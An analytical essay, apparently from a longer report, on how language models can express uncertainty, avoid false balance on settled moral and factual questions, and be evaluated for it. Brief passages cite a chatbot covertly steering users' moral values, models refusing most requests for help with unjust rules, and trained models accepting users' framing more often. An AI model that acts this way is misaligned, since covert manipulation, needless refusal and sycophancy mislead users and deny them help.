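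### Training models to express uncertainty

Models don't reliably express uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 research which found that models tend to sound decisive and rarely hedge. It also cites an older study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 percent, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo and colleagues trained a model to state a confidence p between 0 and 1 after each answer. It earned 2p − p² points if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the model's real chance of being right is q, its average score is

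q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²,

which is highest when p = q. The model therefore does best by stating its real chance of being right. Training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.38 to 0.05, and accuracy itself barely changed. The researchers also trained a model to insert a marker wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer without the marker earned 5 points, a right answer with it 3.5, a wrong answer with it 0, and a wrong answer without it −2. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38 to 59 percent.

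Neither method separates disagreement from ignorance, because both need a correct answer to score against. A developer could instead score an answer on euthanasia by whether a randomly chosen informed person agreed with it, but the model might then state the same confidence when the public is divided as when the model is guessing poorly. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that researchers mostly judge uncertainty methods by whether answers are correct, a standard poorly suited to questions on which people disagree.

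Technical labels are little help in finding a method that separates the causes, so it is safer to check what the researchers measured. Guo and colleagues sort errors into "epistemic" and "aleatoric" in two ways, once by the model's stated confidence and once with a language model that ignores it. LaRocco and colleagues use "epistemic" when a system has seen too few similar patients. If that system expressed doubt and then got the answer wrong, Guo and colleagues' confidence rule would label the error "aleatoric", because it reserves "epistemic" for confident errors.

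*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) comes closer to stating a cause. Its method finds passages that conflict or agree in the evidence given to a model, then generates an explanation of how they affect the model's uncertainty. Human raters found these explanations more helpful than ones generated without first finding such passages. A similar method might help a model explain that two ethicists disagree about the scope of consent. But it works only on documents the model has, so it wouldn't reveal that the interpreters' code was missing.

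Developers can also give the model rules to follow. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, propose a small program that chooses a response based on how uncertain the model is. At high uncertainty it warns the user and recommends a qualified expert, at medium uncertainty it gives a partial answer and a reference, and at low uncertainty it gives a full answer with a disclaimer. These rules depend on the amount of uncertainty, not its cause. A question about euthanasia and the interpreter's question could both count as highly uncertain, and the program would then refer both users to an expert. This is good advice for the interpreter, but no expert can settle the moral question about euthanasia.

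A better instruction would have the model finish the sentence "I'm not giving a verdict because…" before it hedges. *Who Gets the Kidney?* used a simple version of this, letting models express indecision between two patients by choosing "flip a coin" in one test and "I need more information" in another. Flipping a coin suits evenly matched claims, while asking for more information suits a gap in the facts. A developer could offer both options at once and see which one the model picks. The model might still pick the wrong one, so the developer would need to check its choice against tests of what it knows.

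### The dementia directive, worked through

In the dementia case, a woman's earlier directive refuses treatment for her pneumonia, but she now says she wants to get better. A reply to her family needs several of these wordings at once. Suppose her daughter asks an assistant whether the family should follow the directive, and the model understands the moral dispute but doesn't know the law in her state. A poor reply might read:

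> This is a complex and deeply personal issue. Laws and opinions vary, and there are strong arguments for honouring both your mother's earlier wishes and her present ones. You may want to consult a professional.

Each sentence is true, but "laws and opinions vary" treats two different problems as one. Opinions vary among the people the daughter might ask. Laws vary from state to state, but her mother is in only one of them, and the model simply hasn't found out what its law requires. "A professional" could mean a doctor, a lawyer or a priest, and the daughter doesn't know what to ask any of them. A better reply might read:

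> I'd call the doctor treating your mother now, explain that she has a directive refusing treatment but is asking to get better, and find out how soon they need a decision. Informed people disagree about whether the directive should outweigh what she wants today. Some think it should, because she wrote it for this situation when she could still judge her life as a whole. Others think she shouldn't lose a life she enjoys because of a decision she no longer remembers. Looking up more facts won't settle that disagreement. I also don't know what the law in your state requires. I haven't checked whether the directive binds her doctors, or who decides if it conflicts with what she says now. The hospital's legal office or a lawyer who handles medical decisions should know. You could ask them whether her saying that she wants treatment cancels the directive. Does the directive name someone to decide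 for her, or mention what to do if she changes her mind? Has a doctor assessed whether she understands this choice? Either could change the answer, and if she does understand, what she says today may settle it.

The call to the doctor comes first because pneumonia is more urgent than the ethical question. The rest of the reply shows the daughter which part she and her family have to think through and which part someone else can answer. If the model can search the web, it should look up the statute before it replies and explain what it found in the third paragraph. The lawyer may also report that the statute doesn't cover this situation. The daughter needs to know about that gap in the law, and the model couldn't have told her about it without checking.

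The parts don't separate perfectly. A doctor can assess how much the mother understands, but it is partly a moral question how much she needs to understand before her current wish outweighs the directive. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to their proposal, that real patients often present several sources of uncertainty at once.

A well-organised hedge may also discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. When the display marked uncertain relations within an answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because the checking seemed already done. The daughter might also assume that everything outside the third paragraph is reliable. Giving her a person to call and a question to ask offers some protection, because it makes checking easy.

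### When to abstain, ask or refer

A model should abstain on the part of a question that it doesn't know and can't look up, and still answer the rest. The alternative is to guess and add a hedge. In a study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw a first-person hedge were correct 89.2 percent of the time when the AI was right and 52.0 percent when it was wrong. People without the AI scored 77.9 and 64.7 percent on the same questions. A hedged guess raised accuracy by 11.3 points when it was right and lowered it by 12.7 when it was wrong, so it helps on average if the model is right more than about 53 percent of the time. With an impersonal hedge, the scores were 83.1 and 48.0 percent, and the model would have to be right more than about 76 percent of the time for a guess to help. These thresholds are imprecise, and they assume that if the model abstains, people will look for the answer elsewhere,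 as nearly everyone without the AI did. They also treat all mistakes as equally serious. An interpreter who wrongly explains a term may affect a trial, whereas asking the judge takes her a few seconds, so a model should require much better odds before it guesses at the rule that applies to her.

People may also find it hard to ignore a guess once they can get one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without AI suspended judgment at rates of 36 and 44 percent in two versions of a study. When participants could ask an AI tool, they almost never suspended judgment, although they were still free to do so.

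Asking the user is better than abstaining when the user knows the missing fact and the answer depends on it. But questions can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before it answered. Each person saw one sound answer and two that broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the user had a one-week deadline.

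| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood, but they were less likely to catch mistakes on the topics it had asked about. They accepted 60 percent of answers with a flaw on one of those topics and 43 percent of answers with a flaw elsewhere. The same could happen to the man choosing a care home for his father. If the assistant asks whether his father would want a private room and then recommends a home that has them, the man may not notice that the home costs more than he said he could pay. An assistant should ask only what could change its answer, then repeat the user's requirements beside its recommendation so the user can compare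 them.

A referral should name a kind of person and a question that person can answer. An experienced interpreter can tell a colleague what the code requires. Nobody can give the family that kind of answer to the moral part of the dementia case, but a hospital ethics committee can help them think it through, and an old friend may know what the mother feared when she signed. The model should say that this is why it suggests them, or the family may take the committee's opinion as a ruling. If someone could be harmed soon, the model should give the referral before any discussion.

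General disclaimers are a poor substitute for telling the reader which kind of uncertainty is meant. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, and people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. The study was exploratory, and accuracy, tone and disclaimers didn't vary independently, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

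A simpler objection to Atf and Lewis's rules, which would put a disclaimer on everything, is that the disclaimers wouldn't help the user decide which answers to check. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry a disclaimer, an answer with one has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, which is what the user would have assumed anyway. If only 20 carry one, and they include 8 of the 10 wrong answers, an answer with a disclaimer has a 40 percent chance of being wrong and an answer without one has a 2.5 percent chance. The interpreter will also pay more attention to "I don't know your court's rule" if the model hasn't attached a similar warning to its last 50 replies.

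## Finding and correcting false balance

Clear wording doesn't help if the model treats a settled question as open. "Informed people disagree about this" is a good explanation for withholding a verdict on euthanasia, but it is false when the question is settled. Critics of journalism complained about this error, called false balance, long before ChatGPT, and most of the evidence on how it affects readers comes from studies of the news.

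### Balance in newspapers

American reporters have traditionally covered disputes by giving each side roughly equal attention. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a similar government rule for broadcasters, the Fairness Doctrine of 1949, which required licensed stations to cover controversial political issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid those issues instead.

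Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined how the habit of balanced reporting affected coverage of climate change. They found 3,543 news stories about global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002, and analysed a random sample of 636. Of these, 340 covered whether human activity was contributing to the warming.

| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of stories |
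|---|---|
| Presented only the case that it exists | 5.9% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised that it exists | 35.3% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.6% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised doubt | 6.2% |

Scientists broadly agreed that people were contributing to climate change, and in 1988 and 1989 most stories reflected this. Balanced stories became the norm from 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics began to appear regularly in the news. A plan leaked in 1998 showed that industry groups meant to recruit and train sympathetic scientists, and to measure their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Dearden saw this weakness in treating every disputed question as controversial.

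Boykoff and Boykoff also cite an explanation of false balance that fits language models well. Reporters seldom have the time or expertise to check a scientific claim, so they quote both sides. A reporter who can't tell which scientist is right can still write a balanced story, and readers won't know that the balance came from the reporter's ignorance.

Of the 367 stories that discussed what to do about global warming, 78 percent gave similar attention to cautious, voluntary measures and urgent, mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff count this as bias too, since scientists had called for immediate action. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) objects that they confused scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection seems right, because climate scientists can estimate the damage a delay would cause but have no special authority over how much people should pay now to spare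 their grandchildren that damage. So some of the 78 percent was probably fair reporting of a contested question, while the 53 percent is much harder to defend.

### What readers infer from two sides

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, directly tested what readers conclude, which an analysis of newspapers can't show. He showed 393 people how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. Nearly all the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars (93 percent agreed and 2 percent disagreed), but they were split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38 percent agreed and 36 percent disagreed). Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a comment from one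 economist on each side.

When the economists mostly agreed, people who read the two comments perceived less agreement than people who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments misled them even though the exact percentages were on the same screen and participants knew that Koehler had picked one comment from each side. When the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

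Three experiments with film reviews gave similar results. People estimated the overall scores of ten films from the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Those who also saw excerpts from the best and worst review of each film distinguished good films from mediocre ones less sharply, with small to moderate effects of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest in the experiment where people had to rate each excerpt, and so had to read it. This suggests that the effect could be stronger in ordinary news stories, where a vivid quotation attracts more attention than a statistic.

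Other research mostly supports this. Koehler describes earlier studies in which people who read balanced articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism perceived more disagreement among experts. Koehler also describes two studies that had mixed results. Northwestern University (2022) reports later research on climate coverage that found false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus.

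People's own beliefs may change less than their impression of expert opinion. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* cites one experiment in which telling people about the scientific consensus didn't change their beliefs about climate change, and another in which it didn't increase their support for climate policies. Koehler's participants also had little reason to care about unnamed films or a carbon tax, whereas someone with strong opinions about abortion may ignore whichever comment they dislike.

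### From facts to moral questions

Koehler didn't test moral questions, but his most likely explanations would apply to them. One is that people give too much weight to a comment even when they know someone chose it for being unusual. Another is that two opposing comments make people think of opinion as split in half. Both could happen to someone who reads a paragraph for slavery and a paragraph against it.

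The journalist's remedy is harder for a model to use on moral questions. A reporter can add that 97 percent of climate scientists accept a human contribution to climate change, but a model has no comparable group of experts to cite on whether slavery is wrong. Polls of the public or of ethicists would be weak evidence here, so the model has to give reasons instead. It could answer, "Yes, it's wrong. People aren't property, and the usual defences relied on false claims about the people enslaved or ignored what happened to them."

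If the user asks what slavery's defenders said, the model can explain their arguments and what is wrong with each one. It should criticize each argument right after presenting it, because Koehler's participants were misled even with the correct figures in front of them. If the model spent three paragraphs on the slaveholders' case and then added "however, this is now widely rejected", that sentence would be a weaker correction than the figures Koehler's participants saw.

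The model can still cite expert agreement on the factual parts of a moral question, and a professional code on questions like the court interpreter's.

### What the existing tests reward

Developers mostly test for political bias, which is a different problem. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics in US politics. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and the other for one in favour of Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were about equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66.

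This test can't detect false balance because it has no category for settled questions. If a tester added a pair about slavery, a model that argued equally well for and against would pass, and a model that argued well only against would fail. Those results wouldn't always be wrong, since a novelist may need a convincing speech for a slaveholder. But some prompts ask whether the model itself would support something, and giving both sides of slavery equal treatment in those answers would be false balance.

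Anthropic's researchers also measured how often a reply acknowledged opposing views. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes the method, in which a grader scores each reply from 1, for a clear and direct argument, to 5, for a reply so hedged that its position is hard to find. *Jagged Judges* (2026) prints the full scale. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of replies, the highest share of the six models. Acknowledging opposing views often may be good on immigration policy but would be bad on slavery, so the same scale could measure false balance if someone applied it to settled questions.

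The choice of grader matters too. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one said little more than that the issue is complex and people disagree about it. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. A developer who used GPT-5 as the grader could end up rewarding empty hedges.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 Thinking checks each reply for five faults:

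- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors.

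Because of the word "legitimate", a plain answer to a settled question isn't penalised, as long as the grader recognises that the question is settled. But the list has no entry for adding a side that doesn't deserve to be there. A model that surveyed the views on every question wouldn't be marked down for it, and would avoid the faults of one-sidedness and personal opinion. The test therefore can't detect false balance and may reward it, even though OpenAI's Model Spec forbids false neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) criticises companies' tests more broadly for not asking people to judge the replies and not rigorously defining terms such as "balance".

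According to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 Washington Post test rewarded false balance. The Post treated an answer as balanced if it gave both left-leaning and right-leaning arguments. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post classed "yes" as the right-wing answer, although most Republicans would reject it, so a model that simply said no would have looked biased.

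The same critique reports a rerun of the test. Under the Post's instructions, which limited answers to 30 words, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments about 80 percent of the time. Without the instructions, the figure was 34 percent. The critic then removed fringe questions, keeping only those on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This cut the figure by more than half, to 16 percent. But the 30 percent rule is based on how many people hold an opinion, so it is better at identifying live political disputes than reasonable ones.

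Rubrics written by experts can have a different gap, where they penalise false balance about facts but reward it about morals. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes rules for grading neutrality that penalise false equivalence between claims with strong and weak evidence. They also ask for balance on "should" questions, as do the rules in *NewsBench* (2026). A grader who took this literally would reward an answer that gave two sides on "Should slavery be legal?" In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, experts scored answers partly on whether they avoided normative language, so an answer could lose marks for calling torture wrong.

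### How often models show false balance

Models seem to avoid false balance on famous factual questions. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) measured false balance about climate science in three models and found almost none, even when the user expressed scepticism. One of them, a Llama model, asserted the consensus about three times as strongly when the user was sceptical.

Less famous questions may be harder. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports an audit of five chatbots on subjects such as stem cells and nutrition, in which two experts judged 49.6 percent of the answers problematic. The experts looked particularly for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, but they also scored accuracy and completeness,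 so the share of answers with false balance must have been lower. The researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025, and newer models may do better.

There is little evidence about how models answer settled moral questions. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often remarked that reasonable people can disagree, but it tested them on classic dilemmas, where the remark is fair. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a model gave several perspectives in response to all 84 political prompts. This could reflect good judgment or a habit of giving several perspectives whatever the question. Distinguishing the two would require testing the model on questions with a clear answer.

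Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, come closer. They gave 11 models 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, each translated into seven other languages. A grader placed each reply on a scale from strong rejection to strong endorsement, with "neutral" in the middle. Most models endorsed the restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. But the scenarios involve trade-offs, such as restricting a right after a natural disaster, and nobody had marked which ones have a clear answer, so a neutral reply could be false balance or a fair response.

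Samway and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Javed and colleagues, who found that models hedge at different rates when asked about the rights of different groups. If every group plainly has the right in question, the extra hedging about some of them would be false balance, and particularly harmful because it would suggest that those people's rights are open to debate.

### A test with both kinds of question

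A test needs settled questions to detect false balance, and contested ones to check that a model isn't giving firm answers to everything. Suppose a tester asks two systems 100 questions of each kind.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on contested questions | 90 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Hedges on settled questions (false balance) | 10 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Total hedges | 100 | 100 |
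| Gap between the two hedging rates | 80 points | 10 points |

Both systems hedge on half of the questions, so a tester who counted only hedges would rate them the same. But A hedges mostly where it should, while B hedges almost as often where it shouldn't. With 100 questions of each kind, the 10-point difference between B's two hedging rates has a margin of error of about 14 points, so B may be hedging at random.

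Some of the material for testing whether a system hedges appropriately already exists. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studies debates between models using a question set that includes 220 moral trade-offs with defensible arguments on both sides and 80 questions about clear moral norms. The same division would suit a test of hedging. *FINEST* (2026) gives a prompt for filtering out questions that general morality, common sense or social norms clearly answer, and a tester could use the questions it removes as the settled part of the test. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) selects questions on which human annotators disagree. This helps with the contested part, but a test made only of contested questions would give a perfect score to a system that hedged on everything.

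The settled questions should be ones that models are unlikely to have seen in ethics textbooks. "Is it wrong for a teacher to read a pupil's diary aloud to amuse the class?" is better than another question about slavery. Some of the right answers should be "no", as with "Is it wrong for a widow to remarry?", so that a system that condemns everything doesn't appear to have good judgment. The tester should also check whether the answers are correct, because a system's hedging rate won't show that it answered 90 settled questions firmly but got 15 of them wrong.

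To detect ignorance presented as balance, which neither half of this test does, the tester can add questions with settled but obscure answers, such as whether a court interpreter may explain a term, and sort the replies by content. The tester then asks the questions again with the relevant code or rule in the prompt. For 50 such questions, System A's results might look like this.

| Reply | Without the rule | With the rule |
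|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 12 | 44 |
| "I don't know the rule" | 8 | 1 |
| "People disagree" | 30 | 5 |

The eight admissions of ignorance are honest, and the tester shouldn't count them as false balance. The 30 claims of disagreement are false, and 25 of them disappeared once A had the rule, so ignorance probably caused most of them.

These results would also make A's 90 correct hedges on contested questions weaker evidence of competence. A system that outputs "people disagree" whenever it lacks the relevant knowledge will still be correct when the question is contested. The tester would have to ask A to explain the opposing views before giving it full credit.

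### Correcting the error

The right correction for false balance depends on its cause. If the cause is ignorance, giving the system a search tool or the relevant documents should help. If the cause is habit, the developer has to change the system's instructions or training, most obviously by rewarding firmer answers.

Training a system to be more decisive can make things worse. Suppose a developer trains System B this way, and it then hedges on 30 contested questions and 20 settled ones. False balance has fallen from 45 cases to 20, so a test with only settled questions would show a large improvement. But false certainty has risen from 45 cases to 70, and the gap between the hedging rates is still 10 points, so B is no better at telling contested questions from settled ones.

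In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for the quality of its moral arguments. The model began to commit to verdicts more readily and to change them less when the options were reordered. But it also accepted the user's framing more often and got worse at identifying the morals of fables. A developer who checked only for firmness and consistency would have considered the training a success.

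It is safer to train the system on settled and contested questions together, rewarding a verdict on the settled ones and a fair account of the views on the contested ones. The developer should then test the system on new questions, because it could have memorised which topics are settled.

### Choosing under doubt

A system often can't be sure whether a question is contested, but it can still choose sensibly by comparing the expected harm from each error. Let p be the probability that the question is contested, and suppose false certainty does three times as much harm as false balance.

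- A verdict is an error if the question is contested, so its expected cost is 3p.
- Presenting several views is an error if the question is settled, so its expected cost is 1 − p.

Presenting several views is better when 1 − p < 3p, or when p is above 25 percent. More generally, if false certainty is r times as bad as false balance, the threshold is 1/(1 + r). It is 50 percent if the errors are equally bad and 10 percent if false certainty is nine times as bad.

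The three questions sorted earlier give these results.

| Question | Chance that it is contested | Cost of a verdict | Cost of several views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the law allow same-sex marriage? | 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Is it wrong to buy meat from factory farms? | 55% | 1.65 | 0.45 |
| Would it be wrong to clone a person if it were safe? | 75% | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The system should give a verdict on same-sex marriage and present several views on the other two. The marriage result is close, and it would reverse if false certainty were more than four times as bad as false balance. It would also reverse if the system had a 10 percent chance of picking the wrong side of a settled question and that mistake carried a loss of 5, because the expected loss from giving a verdict would rise by 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.40, to 1.00.

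The calculation goes wrong if the system treats its own ignorance as evidence that a question is contested. A system that knows nothing about interpreters' codes might put the chance that the interpreter's question is contested at 50 percent. The expected loss would then be 1.50 for a verdict and 0.50 for several views, so the system would present several views and mislead her. It should also consider looking up the code or admitting that it doesn't know the rule, which might take a minute of her time but would do far less harm than either error. The system should therefore find out what it can before it uses the formula.

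On close questions, an AI system can also reduce both problems by giving a verdict, stating the best objection to it, and saying how sure it is.

### How much each error should cost

The three-to-one ratio is an assumption, and people who favour more balance would set it higher, partly because a model with hundreds of millions of users could influence moral opinion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests that this worry is realistic. However, its chatbot had instructions not to reveal which way it was steering people, and an openly stated verdict gives users a better chance to resist.

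The number of users doesn't by itself justify a higher ratio, because it multiplies both errors. If a model treats a settled question as open, hundreds of millions of people hear that too. A better argument is that people can recover more easily from false balance, because they have read several views and the reasons for them and can still work out which is right. Someone who reads only a mistaken verdict may never see the argument against it.

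People who favour balance can also point to past moral mistakes. In 1960, a model that followed medical opinion would have told gay men that they were ill. If it had presented several views, its users would at least have learned that some people disagreed. Today's developers can't know which of the moral views they are sure of will look as bad in 60 years.

Treating a question as open can also be a moral mistake. A model that presented both sides of the slavery debate in 1800 would have helped the slaveholders, because they only needed things to stay the same. Boykoff and Boykoff observe that new and complex ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so equal time tends to favour the status quo.

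The main argument against erring towards balance is that it makes indefensible views seem legitimate. *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that AI should be decisive when the evidence overwhelmingly points one way. Koehler's results support this, because his participants became less aware of agreement mainly where it was strong. People who want to keep an indefensible practice don't need to win the argument if they can persuade everyone that the question is still open.

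False balance also leaves people without help they need. Suppose a woman writes that her husband keeps her bank card and reads her messages, and asks whether she is wrong to object. "Couples have different expectations about privacy and money" is true, but it may persuade her to put up with his behavior. *Blind Refusal* (2026) documents a related failure, in which models refused instead of giving balanced answers but left users in much the same position. When users asked for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, models declined in 75 percent of responses, even when they had discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience.

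So a single ratio for every question would be a mistake. On how to vote in a referendum on euthanasia, false certainty could influence a whole country, and users lose little by making up their own minds. For the woman with the controlling husband, false balance may well be the worse error. If it is three times as bad as false certainty, the threshold rises to 75 percent. Unless the model is at least that confident that informed people would disagree, it should tell her that she isn't wrong to object.
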